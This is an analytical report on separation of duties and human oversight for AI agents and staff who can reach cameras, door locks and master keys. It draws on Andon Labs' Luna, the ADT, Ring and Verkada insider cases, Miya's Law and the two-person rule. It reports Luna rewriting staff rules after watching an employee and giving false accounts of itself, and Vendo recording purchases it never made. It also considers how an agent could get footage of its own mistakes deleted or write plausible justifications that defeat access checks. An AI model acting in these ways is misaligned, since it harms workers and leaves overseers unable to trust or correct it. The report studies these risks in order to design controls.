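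Brivo doesn't describe such a check. Trimble praises agents partly because installers can build connections "without hiring a developer". That saves a small firm a lot of money, but it also removes someone who might have asked about the expired card. The temporary keys are a better design in this respect, because an error in one lasts only until the key expires.

### The case for keeping agents to advice

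Some security practitioners want agents to recommend actions and leave the decisions to people. In *AI agents in physical security*, an article on the trade site asmag.com, Evgeny Goncharov of Kaspersky and Martin Zugec of Bitdefender discuss agents that protect cameras and door controllers from hackers. Cutting off a suspicious device may be safe on an office network, but Zugec warns that if the device runs a door or a camera, a mistake means "a locked door, a blind camera" or a gap in coverage during an incident.

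Goncharov worries mainly about false alarms, and says agents are not yet trusted or explainable enough to respond fully autonomously. Zugec thinks the AI is capable enough but the buildings aren't ready, because many owners lack a complete list of their devices, an accurate network map or a record of who is responsible for what. Zugec's objection will outlast Goncharov's as models improve, because a better model still won't have information that nobody recorded, such as an installer moving a camera last year.

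Under the article's proposal, an agent could automatically open a ticket about outdated software, but would need stronger review before disabling a camera or cutting off a door controller. That seems about right. Both experts work for companies that sell cybersecurity products, though neither company obviously gains from advising caution.

Rachelle Loyear, of the guard company Allied Universal, and the consultant Jeffrey Slotnick also want people to make the decisions, though Allied Universal has a commercial interest in that. In their example in Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians*, an AI flags someone who keeps approaching a side entrance in the rain at 3:42 a.m. An analyst checks the video and the door log, concludes that the person probably wants shelter, and notices that this is the third such incident in ten days. In the morning, a manager arranges better lighting and moves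 a camera.

If an agent had cleared all three alarms as harmless, it would have been right each time, and the manager might never have heard about them. But Loyear and Slotnick also imagine someone who loiters at different loading docks every Friday afternoon in different uniforms, a pattern that an AI could notice and no single patrol officer would. Their article therefore makes a stronger case for having people decide how to respond than for having them do the monitoring.

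The main argument against waiting for a person is the delay. ASIS International's *Risk vs Reward* describes the 2025 Louvre robbery, in which police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves fled. A French official said a slightly faster alert and a stronger window would have been enough. An agent could have sent the faster alert without having any control of the museum's doors.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, disagrees with the practitioners more fundamentally. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, says that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The profile gives no argument for this, but one example of human oversight failing would be an approver who has stopped reading the requests. The company puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, including a shop with security cameras, to find out what goes wrong.

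### Luna and the staff handbook

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and prints. Tom Ryan reported for RetailWire that Luna had a $100,000 budget and instructions to make a profit. It chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. According to blooloop, which quotes the company's launch post, Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It used them to advertise jobs, interview applicants by phone and hire staff.

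PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, then rewrote the employee handbook with stricter rules on phone use during shifts. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, called the moment "dystopian".

Many small shopkeepers watch their staff, make the rules and set the shifts, and would be annoyed to see an employee on a phone. Luna combined the same duties, but it can watch whenever the shop is open, and no person had to agree that using a phone in a quiet hour justified a rule. In a larger company, a guard might see the employee, a manager would decide whether it mattered, and a personnel department would change the handbook, so any of them could drop the matter.

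*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the surveillance as a direct harm to workers' rights. The reported facts are milder. An employee used a phone, and the rules became stricter for everyone.

Luna could also hear customers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* reports that when a reporter visited, Luna picked up the conversation and a note about the reporter appeared on the shop's touchscreen. A customer said, "It's listening to us."

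### What Andon Labs kept

Andon Labs kept for itself the duties with the most serious consequences for staff, formally employing the two workers and guaranteeing their pay and legal protections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added "For now."

The word "alone" means Luna may still have a say. Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, Luna claimed in its post *On Running a Real Business* that it can "technically" fire employees but would not do so lightly. Since Andon Labs is the legal employer, a person there would presumably have to carry out the dismissal, but that person would be a real check on Luna only if they were willing to refuse.

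The same post describes how Luna and the company divide the work. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the right strategy is unclear. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to employees' schedules, before any person saw them. The schedule changes are less worrying because pay is guaranteed, so a bad decision might take up a worker's free evening but should not reduce their wages.

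Under this arrangement, the agent decides when to involve a person. A broken checkout is an obvious reason to ask for help, but Luna apparently treated the phone rule as routine, and an agent won't refer a decision it doesn't recognise as sensitive. Genetec's approval step is stronger on this point if the software, rather than the agent, decides which actions need approval, but the company doesn't say who or what makes that choice.

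Luna's own account is also weak evidence of what it can do. According to PYMNTS, Luna falsely told a reporter that it had signed the lease and that the shop sold tea. Its list of what it can access covers money, messages, the website, hiring and scheduling, but leaves out the cameras. Someone online had asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from people's, and the post gave a few examples in response. An owner who wants to know an agent's permissions should check its accounts and the log in the system that carried out its commands.

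About 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which is a good sign for its resistance to deception. But it lost track of several orders under the load and recorded purchases it hadn't made, Lichtenberg reports. Clark and Wilson separated doing a job from recording it to prevent this sort of false entry, which in Vendo's case involved no dishonesty.

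### What each agent can see, change and undo

| Agent | What it can see | What it can change | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient.ai's agents | Every connected camera, and door alarms | Which events and alarms reach a person | A wrongly cleared alarm, if someone finds it in time |
| An assistant using Genetec's connector | What the administrator allows | Settings for doors and other devices | A wrong setting, once someone notices |
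| An agent using the Vinkius server | Brivo doors, users, credentials and entries | Whether a door is locked, for a moment | Nothing, once someone has walked in |
| Luna | The shop's cameras, bank account and sales | Stock, prices, shifts and staff rules | Most of its decisions, at some cost |

Luna has the widest powers in the table, but most of its mistakes are fairly easy to fix. Andon Labs can restore the old handbook in a minute, and employees will notice a new rule because they have to follow it. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a more expensive mistake, but the shop can mark down the candles. Andon Labs can't undo the watching itself, since staff who know their manager may be looking through the camera will behave differently even if Luna never writes another rule.

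The momentary unlock is a much smaller power, but it is the hardest to reverse, so approval beforehand helps most there. For alarms that Ambient.ai clears, a later review is more practical, but it has to happen before the system deletes the footage. An agent that could also shorten how long the system keeps recordings could cause footage of its mistakes to be deleted before anyone reviewed it.

None of Luna's listed tools opens a lock. If Andon Labs added one that did, Luna could watch the employees, write their work rules and shut them out of the shop, while the company would still handle their pay and contracts.

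## Staff who misused access to customers' cameras

Employees of security companies have been able to watch people through cameras for years, as Luna now can, and some have used that access to spy on customers and colleagues. Court and regulatory documents on ADT, Ring and Verkada describe which duties each company had combined, which check was missing and what happened afterward. The evidence is strongest for ADT, because its technician admitted the facts in a guilty plea, while Ring and Verkada settled without admitting or denying the US government's allegations.

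### ADT: installing and viewing

ADT installs alarms and cameras in American homes. Customers control them through an app, and anyone whose email address is on the account can use it. Telesforo Aviles, an ADT technician in the Dallas area, routinely added his own address to customers' accounts, according to *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas, 2021). He told some customers that he needed to add himself temporarily to test the system, and he added himself to other accounts without telling the customers.

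Over four and a half years, Aviles accessed roughly 200 customer accounts more than 9,600 times, or about six times a day. He noted which homes had attractive women and watched people naked or having sex. A federal judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison.

ADT (2020) says it learned of the case when a customer phoned about an unfamiliar email address on their account. The company investigated, found that Aviles had added one to 220 customers' accounts, fired him and reported him to law enforcement. ADT doesn't mention any earlier warning from its own systems.

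ADT could have separated two of Aviles's duties, checking that cameras worked and controlling who could use the customer's account afterwards. A technician needs to see the picture briefly to check a camera, but deciding who may use the account is the customer's job. This was also ADT's policy, and the company calls what Aviles did "neither necessary nor permitted". Yet a function meant for servicing the system let him do it. NIST's control on separation of duties is meant to prevent this mismatch between what staff are permitted to do and what the system lets them do. Aviles also kept his access for years after the visit, when it could have expired automatically as he left.

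Afterwards, ADT said it would remove the ability in its next software update. That is the best of its changes because it works even if nobody is paying attention. According to ADT, customers now also get an automatic email when someone adds a user, and a list of authorised users at the end of each visit and every quarter. The company also added software to detect abnormal account activity.

The emails make the customer the second party. Customers have a stronger reason to care than a reviewer in ADT's office, and a customer exposed Aviles. But as far as ADT's account shows, the other 219 customers had not reported the unfamiliar email address. In *ADT Technician Pleads Guilty to Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021), the prosecutors' earlier release, the FBI encourages everyone to review their authorised users. Few people will do that unprompted, so emailing customers when the list changes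 is an improvement.

The same account could control more than cameras. The *Doty v ADT complaint* (2020), a customer's lawsuit, alleges that any technician could have used the weakness to open customers' locks. ADT says the added address would have let Aviles operate the app "as a verified user". Neither of the prosecutors' releases mentions him opening a lock. National Law Review reports that a federal court in Florida dismissed only part of the lawsuit in December 2020, but a ruling at that stage doesn't establish that the allegations are true. If they are, a technician who needed to check a camera's picture could also unlock the front door of any home with a connected lock.

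### Ring: supporting and viewing

Amazon's Ring sells doorbells and indoor cameras that many customers put in bedrooms and nurseries. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Ring in May 2023. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017, Ring let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's recordings, and that until July 2017, nothing in Ring's systems or procedures stopped them from downloading the videos.

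Hardly any of the staff needed as much access as they had. A support agent might need one customer's video to fix a fault, but could also watch thousands of customers who had never asked for help. An engineer working on a floodlight camera might need some outdoor footage, but could also view footage from customers' bedrooms.

Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". A female colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after seeing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

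The supervisor's first answer was bad, but it may have been accurate. When engineers routinely open strangers' videos, another engineer doing so looks like normal work. If Ring had limited each engineer to the footage for one project, opening a single bedroom recording would have stood out. Least privilege therefore limits the damage and also makes misuse easier to spot in a log. This is a problem for AI agents like Ambient.ai's, which scan every connected camera all day, because no amount of viewing by them would look abnormal.

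Ring narrowed access in stages. In September 2017 it required support agents to get the customer's consent, but hundreds of other people still had full access. In January 2018, a second employee watched a female colleague's stored videos. The next month Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see, and a year later it required most staff to get the customer's consent.

Some misuse fell outside these rules or got past them. In May 2018, an employee told a customer's ex-husband about the customer's recordings. Limits on viewing can't stop someone with a legitimate reason to watch a video from talking about it afterwards. A whistleblower also told Ring that, between March 2018 and September 2019, a former employee had given people Ring devices and then watched their videos without their knowledge.

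According to the FTC, Ring "has no idea how many instances" of misuse took place before February 2019, because it lacked basic monitoring. Ring had let staff who supported the product view all customers' videos, without limiting access by need or having a second party check what they watched. Amazon denied breaking the law and said Ring had fixed the problems years earlier, CBS News reported. The FTC's dates partly support the claim about when the problems were fixed, since the last change the FTC lists came four years before the lawsuit.

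A federal judge approved the settlement in June 2023. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring had to pay $5.8 million and may let staff view private recordings only for listed purposes, such as answering a court order, preventing harm or doing something the customer has expressly agreed to. It must limit each person's access to what their job requires, check every year that they still need it, and log each time they open a recording. Outside assessors approved by the FTC will examine the programme for 20 years and may not rely mainly on what Ring's managers tell them.

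The order also required Ring to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed for research and, where technically feasible, any algorithms developed from them. Deletion is about as close as anyone can come to undoing a viewing, though it doesn't change what the viewers remember.

Its wording leaves a gap for AI agents. The list of permitted purposes restricts "human review", and the logging rule covers "employee and contractor access", but an agent is neither. If Ring used an agent to process recordings, its broader duty to protect them against unauthorised use would still apply. The specific limits might not, at least when no employee was directing the agent.

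### Verkada: viewing and reviewing the log

Verkada sells cameras and door systems to organisations including schools and hospitals, and its support staff can view customers' cameras remotely. On 8 March 2021, an intruder took over a support account with "Super Admin" privileges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). The account gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder got into thousands of them and saw patients in psychiatric hospitals and prisoners in their cells.

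According to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident, the attackers viewed video or images from 97 customers. For eight of these, they also got data from the door system, including badge credentials. The intrusion began with one support account, which Verkada had given far more access than any one support request needs. The attackers gained all of that access through the account, so they didn't need a dishonest employee.

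The intruder went to the press, and Verkada learned of the intrusion only when a news organisation asked it for comment. *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack*, by Cloudflare, an affected customer, puts the first unauthorised access 27 hours before a reporter contacted Cloudflare.

Verkada had received warnings before the March breach. After a separate intrusion in December 2020, investigators could not tell whether anyone had taken data because the company's logging was too poor. They advised Verkada to stop letting people share accounts and to improve its alerts. The month before the March breach, another firm reported serious weaknesses in administrative privileges and monitoring.

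Three former employees told Bloomberg that more than 100 Verkada employees could look through customers' cameras (*Verkada workers had extensive access to private customer cameras*, The Star, 2021). Two said that even sales staff and interns had Super Admin accounts, according to the same report in The Japan Times (2021). One former employee said that staff had to enter a reason for viewing a camera, but that nobody checked the reasons and "you could even just enter a single space", according to Hypertext. Super Admins could reportedly also unhide a video feed that a customer had set to private.

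Verkada replied that it trained staff, including support staff, not to view customers' cameras without permission. The former employees were anonymous, and no court has tested what they said. But the government's complaint also alleges that Verkada failed to apply least privilege and had no centralised logging. If the former employees are right, viewers wrote their own justifications and nobody else read them, so in effect each viewer reviewed their own access.

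The best-documented misuse by Verkada staff involved cameras in the company's own offices, not customers' cameras. Vice's *Surveillance Startup Used Own Cameras to Harass Coworkers* (2020) reports that in August 2019 a sales director used face search to find pictures of colleagues and posted them in a private chat channel where members made sexual jokes about women at the company. All staff could use the office cameras because the sales team demonstrated them to potential customers.

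Nine other people were in the channel, yet the company's human resources team heard of it only in February 2020, about six months later. The chief executive first let those he disciplined keep their jobs if they gave up some of their stock. In October, after the press coverage, he dismissed three people, partly because managers had failed to report what they knew. Simon and Zurko argued that involving a second person raises the risk of exposure. The nine others made little difference for half a year, probably because they were the offender's friends and coworkers. A second party needs some independence from the first. Using one copy of an AI agent to check another raises the same problem.

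Verkada told Fortune (2021) that it had disabled all its internal administrator accounts after the breach. Verkada (2021) also promised to notify customers whenever its staff accessed their data, and to set up a committee to oversee security. Like ADT's emails, the notices would let someone other than the viewer review the access. That July, however, an outside assessor found a fault that let attackers retrieve other organisations' video.

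The US Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) ended the government's action in September 2024. It requires Verkada, for 20 years, to limit access to what each job requires, document regular reviews of who has access, monitor its networks for unusual activity and pay for outside assessments. Verkada also had to pay $2.95 million, but the FTC explains that this was for unwanted marketing emails. The order sets no penalty for the cameras, and the complaint's factual allegations don't mention the misuse of the office cameras.

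Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the settlement but urged caution about telling businesses exactly how to protect personal information. The Verkada and Ring orders give that caution some support. Verkada must monitor its networks and equipment for unusual activity from any source, which would include an AI agent. Ring's logging rule is more precise about recordings, but it refers to employees and contractors, so it may not cover an AI agent.

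### What CERT recommends and what its cases can show

The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insiders since 2001. Its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* recommends enforcing separation of duties and least privilege, and monitoring privileged users more strictly than others. It also recommends that organisations learn what normal activity looks like, so they can spot unusual activity, and that they remove people's access when they leave.

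ADT, Ring and Verkada would all have done better by following this advice. But an organisation has to cut excessive permissions before it defines normal activity, or it will learn to treat the use of those permissions as normal. Ring's supervisor dismissed the complaint because of his or her idea of what was normal.

CERT bases the guide partly on a large collection of real cases from sources such as court records and news reports. They are good evidence of how insiders operated, what access they had and which warnings their employers missed. Most of the cases concern fraud, sabotage or the theft of business secrets, so an employee who watches customers undress is not a typical case.

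The collection includes only detected cases, so it can't show how common insider misuse is or what share of insiders get caught. Aviles, an ADT technician, might not have been caught if one customer in Dallas had not looked at the list of users. Insiders who are never caught may also behave differently from those who are, for example by watching two accounts instead of 200.

Public cases are also biased in the other direction, because a company whose software blocks a technician on the first attempt has no victims to notify and probably no court case. The cases that become public therefore tend to be ones where controls failed, so it would be wrong to conclude from ADT and Ring that automated detection doesn't work. Those cases do show that a company can miss thousands of improper viewings when it relies on staff to behave and on bystanders to speak up.

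To find out how well a control works, researchers would need to compare companies that have it with similar companies that don't, and count attempts as well as successes. Neither CERT's collection nor the court documents allow that.

### Which controls depend on fear

Ring's handbook banned misuse of data, and ADT had a policy against what Aviles did. Such rules rely largely on people wanting to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and here they failed even with humans. An AI agent may well follow a written rule most of the time, but the threat of punishment adds little because the agent has no wages to lose and nobody can jail it. Ring's reviewers must now promise to view recordings only for the specified purpose. The same promise from an agent would provide almost no assurance, since the agent could produce one for every video it opened.

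Verkada's box for entering a reason might become less useful if AI agents filled it in. A person who types a single space leaves something suspicious in the log, but an agent would write a plausible reason every time, whether or not it had a good one. The company would do better to have software refuse access unless the customer has an open support request for that camera.

An agent also lacks the motive that drove Aviles and the Ring employee, but it can act for someone who has it. If a Ring engineer had asked an agent to find the videos, the engineer's fear of being caught and fired would still have mattered, provided that the log showed who instructed the agent. Agents may also do harm without a dishonest person directing them, and researchers have tested AI models in the position of an insider to see when they do.

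Logging deters people from misusing their access and helps catch those who do. With an agent acting alone, it is more dependable for detection than for deterrence. Somebody still has to read the log and be able to revoke the agent's access. Informal checks by coworkers would mostly disappear. A colleague noticed what Ring's employee was doing, but an agent views video on a server, where no one is likely to see it happen. Reviewers would have to look for misuse deliberately, perhaps by checking a sample of what the agent opened against the task it had at the time.

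Limits built into the software would work on AI agents without changes. A service account that can't add users, or that expires at the end of a visit, restricts technicians and agents equally well. So does Ring's consent requirement, if the customer gives consent directly through the app. If the agent instead reports that the customer agreed, as a support worker might, the company has to trust the agent that the requirement is meant to check.

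Notices to customers also don't rely on deterring the viewer, but they work only if customers read them. ADT's email about a new user would work unchanged for an agent, since users are rarely added. Verkada's promise to report every access by its staff would be harder to extend to agents, because an agent that looked at a customer's cameras every minute would generate so many notices that the customer would soon stop reading them. The company would have to limit notices to unusual events, such as an agent exporting a recording or opening a camera that the customer had marked private.

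Outside assessments remain effective whether people or software watch the recordings, because they put pressure on the company. Ring's chief executive must certify every year that the company is following the order, and has the same reasons to worry about a false certificate in either case.

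## Maintenance workers, master keys and Miya's Law

ADT's technician kept his access to customers' cameras for years after he had finished the job. Maintenance workers in large apartment complexes often have standing access too, through a master key that lets them into tenants' homes. This is practical because a worker with a dozen repairs to do can't wait for each tenant to come home, and a burst pipe needs immediate repair.

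### The Marcano case

Miya Marcano, a 19-year-old student, lived at the Arden Villas apartments in Orlando, Florida, and worked in the front office. She went missing on 24 September 2021, and searchers found her body eight days later. According to *Tenant Safety* (2022), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of a bill, sheriff's investigators alleged that a maintenance worker at the complex entered her apartment with a master key fob, a small electronic key that opens many apartments, and took her. He died by apparent suicide a few days after she disappeared, so no criminal court tested the evidence against him.

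News 6's *Timeline* (2021), citing the sheriff's statements, reports that the lock recorded a maintenance fob opening Marcano's deadbolt at 2:14 p.m. and a master fob being used to enter at 4:30 p.m. She was still at work. FOX 35 Orlando's *Miya Marcano* reports that the complex later admitted in court documents that it had not made sure staff used master fobs only with a work order or the tenant's knowledge. It also did not have employees sign master fobs out and back in.

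Two other records from that evening were misleading. The manager told deputies that a resident of Marcano's building had placed an emergency work order, but deputies traced the phone number to the maintenance worker and concluded that he was trying to create an alibi, according to News 6's *Orange County deputies release final report in Miya Marcano case* (2022). Marcano's fob also registered at her door around 7 p.m. Because a door log identifies only the fob, investigators had to infer who was holding it, and they surmised that the worker had used it to suggest that she was still moving around.

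If the complex had compared each use of a master fob with its list of repairs, the 4:30 entry would probably have stood out, since none of the official accounts mentions a repair in Marcano's apartment. But as the false work order shows, that comparison works only if someone other than the worker confirms that the request is real, for example by calling the tenant.

### What Miya's Law requires

The Florida Legislature's *Miya's Law* (2022) is named after Marcano and has four provisions on staff, keys and entry. The governor signed it on 27 June 2022.

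Miya's Law requires landlords to have each employee screened as a condition of employment. A consumer reporting agency searches criminal records and sex-offender registries from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The landlord may disqualify someone with a conviction for an offense such as stalking, but doesn't have to. Screening prevents some unauthorized entries by keeping certain people away from the keys. It doesn't stop an employee with a clean record from misusing them, or limit what anyone can open once hired.

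Landlords must also log the issue and return of all keys for each apartment. This log shows who had a key but not who went in. A worker who signs out a master fob at 8 a.m. and returns it at 5 p.m. leaves the same two entries whether he opened three apartments or thirty.

The third provision requires policies for issuing and returning keys, storing unissued keys and controlling access to them. It comes closest to preventing entry, because a worker can't use a key locked in a cabinet he can't open. But each landlord writes its own policy and the law sets no minimum, so a literal reading would allow a policy that lets every maintenance worker take a master fob home.

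Finally, landlords must give at least 24 hours' notice before entering for a repair, up from 12, and must come between 7:30 a.m. and 8 p.m. The notice lets the tenant stay home or call the office to check that the repair is real. Like ADT's emails about new users, it makes the person at risk the second party. A tenant who needs a repair sooner, such as for a failed refrigerator, can consent to earlier entry. But landlords may also enter without notice in an emergency, and "at any time for the protection or preservation of the premises".

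None of the four requires a second person to approve an individual entry. None even requires the landlord to match the use of a key to a work order, the gap that Arden Villas admitted.

Earlier versions in the Florida House came somewhat closer. In February 2022, a committee approved a bill for student apartments that would have required a log of the name, date and time whenever an employee or contractor entered a home. Tenants could have seen the entries for their own apartment, and landlords would have kept the log for two years. A later version covered all complexes with at least 15 apartments, but replaced the log with a list of everyone who had access to a master key or to keys for individual apartments. The final law includes neither the log nor the list. The log would only have recorded visits after they happened, but tenants are well placed to spot a visit with no apparent reason,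 because they know whether anything in their home was broken.

The final law probably would not have saved Marcano. A key log would have shown that the worker had a maintenance fob, which he was supposed to have when on call, and a person planning a crime would not have given 24 hours' notice. The law may do more good in less extreme cases, such as a lost key or a worker who lets himself in to look around, because it is easier to question someone who has signed for the key.

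### Compliance

There is little evidence either way. Inspectors could not enforce many of the new protections until 2023, according to News 6's *Miya Marcano’s murder sparked changes for apartments in Florida* (2022). KeyTrak (2023), which promotes electronic key control, said that the Florida Apartment Association expected the state to start checking compliance as soon as 13 April that year. The state inspects licensed apartments at least annually and can fine a landlord up to $1,000 per offence, or suspend or revoke the licence.

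In December 2022, the state proposed a rule that would have required fairly little paperwork. Glover Law's *DBPR Proposes New Rule on Background Screenings for Apartment Employees* reproduces the text, under which landlords would list employees and their hire dates on their own form. Only people hired from January 2023 on would need screening, so a worker who already had a master key could keep it without a check. The form covers screening but not the key log.

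Florida does not appear to have published a count of violations or a study of the law's effect. Killings are too rare to show whether the law works. A more useful measure would be how often staff use a master key without a matching work order, before and after a landlord starts following the law. Buildings with electronic locks may already have the data.

### What counts as a key

Two definitions make Florida's log weaker than it sounds. The Florida Division of Hotels and Restaurants' *Definitions* (2022), a rule the state last amended in May 2024, defines a key as anything "provided to a tenant or guest" for locking or unlocking their door. A master fob given only to staff does not fit that definition. The rule also limits "employee" to people the establishment employs directly to work on the premises, which excludes independent contractors and temporary agency workers.

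A landlord could use this literal reading to argue for leaving master keys out of the log, but an inspector might reject it. The statute requires a log of "all keys for each dwelling unit", and a master fob opens every unit. The law also followed a killing by a man with a master key, so it would be odd if it did not cover master keys.

Two states that later passed similar laws avoided the problem. The Code of Virginia's *Employees of the landlord; rental dwelling unit keys and electronic key codes* (2023) applies to landlords with more than 200 apartments on one property. Nevada's law took effect on 1 October 2025 and covers developments with more than 50 apartments in its two largest counties, or more than 30 elsewhere, according to the Clark County Bar Association's *Nevada Legislation Impacting Housing*. As introduced, the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 114* (2025) expressly counted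 an access code as a key, and PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, reports that the enacted version does too.

| State | What counts as a key | Must the landlord log keys? | Whom the landlord must screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Anything provided to a tenant or guest to lock or unlock their door | Yes | Direct employees |
| Virginia | Any physical or electronic means of entry | No, but it needs written policies | Applicants for jobs with access to keys |
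| Nevada | Any physical or electronic means of entry, including a code | Yes, on site | Applicants for jobs with access to keys |

According to BillTrack50's summary of the act, Nevada also lets anyone harmed by a violation sue the landlord, so tenants can enforce the law without waiting for an inspector. Neither state requires a second person to approve an entry, and Florida doesn't either.

### What New York City lets a landlord record

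Almost half of renters see value in an app that opens their own front door, according to a survey firm's report that Bosch (2026) describes in *Resident Expectations Is Helping Drive Multifamily Access Control Investment*. Such electronic keys create a record each time someone uses them, and New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act limits what landlords may do with the records. The act was one of the first US laws on the subject, according to *New York City Enacts Tenant Data Privacy Act*, an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

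New York City Council's *Tenant Data Privacy* (2021) applies to apartment buildings where people get in with a fob, a phone, a fingerprint or other digital means. It distinguishes reference data, such as a card number, which the system keeps on file to check a person against, from authentication data, which the system records when the person comes to the door. A landlord needs a tenant's express consent to collect reference data, and may collect only as much of either kind as the system needs. Permitted items include the tenant's name, apartment number and lease dates, and "the time and method of access, solely for security purposes".

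The landlord must destroy authentication data within 90 days or make it anonymous. The landlord must also remove reference data within 90 days of a tenant moving out or a guest's access ending. The landlord may keep data longer if it is needed to detect security incidents, prosecute illegal activity, fix faults or comply with another law.

Landlords may not sell the data, track tenants outside the building or use the system to track tenants' relationships. They may not use entry records to harass or evict anyone. They can't force tenants to use an electronic key for their own apartment, or limit the hours when a tenant may come in unless the tenant asks. But the act itself lets tenants sue only over an unlawful sale, for which they can choose damages of $200 to $1,000. A tenant who thought the landlord had used door records in an eviction would need another legal basis to sue.

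The 90-day limit stops a landlord from building up a long history of when tenants come home. But entry records could also be evidence of misuse by staff, which can take much longer than 90 days to come to light, as it did at ADT. The text may, perhaps by accident, let the landlord keep records of staff entries for longer. It defines a "user" as a tenant or someone whom a tenant has asked the landlord to let in, and authentication data as data about granting a user entry. A maintenance worker with a master fob is neither kind of user.

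Another clause lets owners use the data to grant access to the building and common areas and to "monitor" their entrances and exits, but for apartments it mentions only granting access. Read strictly, it would stop a landlord from reviewing apartment-door records to catch a dishonest worker. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since the act lets the system record times of access for security purposes, but the wording leaves some doubt.

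### When software issues the code

Suppose an AI agent that orders repairs also sends a plumber a door code that works for an hour. The Florida, Virginia and New York texts and Nevada's bill as introduced don't mention AI agents, so what follows is interpretation.

The three states' screening rules apply to people a landlord employs or is about to employ. If an agent replaces the clerk who hands out keys, the landlord has one fewer person to screen, and these laws don't require the software to be tested instead. In Florida, Miya's Law also wouldn't require the plumber to be screened if he worked for an outside firm.

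A landlord in Nevada would have to log the code when the agent issued it, and presumably again when it expired, since expiry is the closest equivalent to returning it. A landlord in Florida might not have to log it at all, because nobody gave it to a tenant. The software would probably record it anyway, and more reliably than a busy clerk with a paper book. But the laws don't stop a landlord from letting the same agent issue codes and keep the log, which NIST's control on separation of duties is meant to prevent.

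Rules on storing unissued keys are harder to apply to electronic codes, because a code doesn't exist until somebody creates it. The closest equivalent is the permission to create codes, so a sensible policy would name the accounts that have it. Virginia's requirement fits better, because landlords there who use electronic codes must have written policies on their "usage and deactivation". A landlord could still comply with a policy that let one agent issue codes for every apartment without asking anyone.

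The notice rule may matter most. An agent can send a notice within seconds, but Florida still requires a 24-hour wait before an ordinary repair unless the tenant agrees to an earlier visit. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Landlord’s access to dwelling unit* also requires 24 hours' notice except in an emergency. In McKinsey's leaking-pipe scenario, the worker enters within minutes while the residents are out. Florida would presumably allow this because the worker is protecting the building.

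Whoever decides that a problem is an emergency also decides whether the tenant gets a day's warning. Apartment agents already make that judgement under rules the landlord sets. If an agent could also issue door codes, it could remove the tenant's chance to object and then open the door. A check by a second party is therefore more valuable for urgent entries than for routine ones, although urgent entries are also where delay does the most harm. An on-call employee could confirm the emergency in a few minutes by looking at a photo of the problem or phoning the tenant.

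New York's act raises a different problem if an outside company supplies the agent. A landlord may share a tenant's entry data with a company that helps to run the door system only if the tenant has expressly authorised it after receiving the company's name, an explanation of what it will do with the data and any privacy policy it has. An AI supplier whose agent issues codes would probably count as such a company. If so, a tenant's permission for the lock supplier would not cover the AI supplier, and a landlord that added an agent to an existing lock system would have to ask every affected tenant again.

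The ban on using entry records to evict tenants is hard to check if one agent handles both rent and doors. In the Raleigh case, the messages about Laura Mack's rent also mentioned the hole in her ceiling, which showed that the sender knew about both. But an agent that had read the door log might press a tenant harder for rent because she seemed to be home, without mentioning the log. A landlord could avoid this problem by denying the rent-collecting agent access to the door log.

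## The two-person rule at nuclear sites

US Air Force crews launch nuclear missiles under the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in the same act or approve it. Florida, Virginia and Nevada let a maintenance worker enter an occupied apartment without a second person's approval. A missile launch is far worse than an improper apartment visit, but the rule's designers had to work out how one person might get around it, and a landlord who wants a second party involved in each entry must do the same.

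### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile that sits in an underground silo. Two officers, a commander and a deputy, control a group of missiles from a buried capsule. At the start of each shift, each officer puts a personal padlock on the metal box that holds the launch keys, according to *Minuteman Missile*, a National Park Service history of the programme.

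The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes how the officers respond to a launch order. They check that the message is real and unlock a box containing two keys. They strap themselves into their chairs and insert the keys into their consoles. The commander calls out codes and the deputy repeats them, then both turn their keys, which are 12 feet apart, at the same moment. Nothing launches until another launch centre or an airborne command post agrees, which the National Park Service calls a second "vote".

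| Feature | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Two padlocks on one box | One officer taking both keys while the other is asleep |
| Two keys turned together | One officer turning the keys one after the other |
| Switches 12 feet apart | One officer turning both keys at once |
| A vote from outside | A launch by two officers who conspire or make the same mistake |

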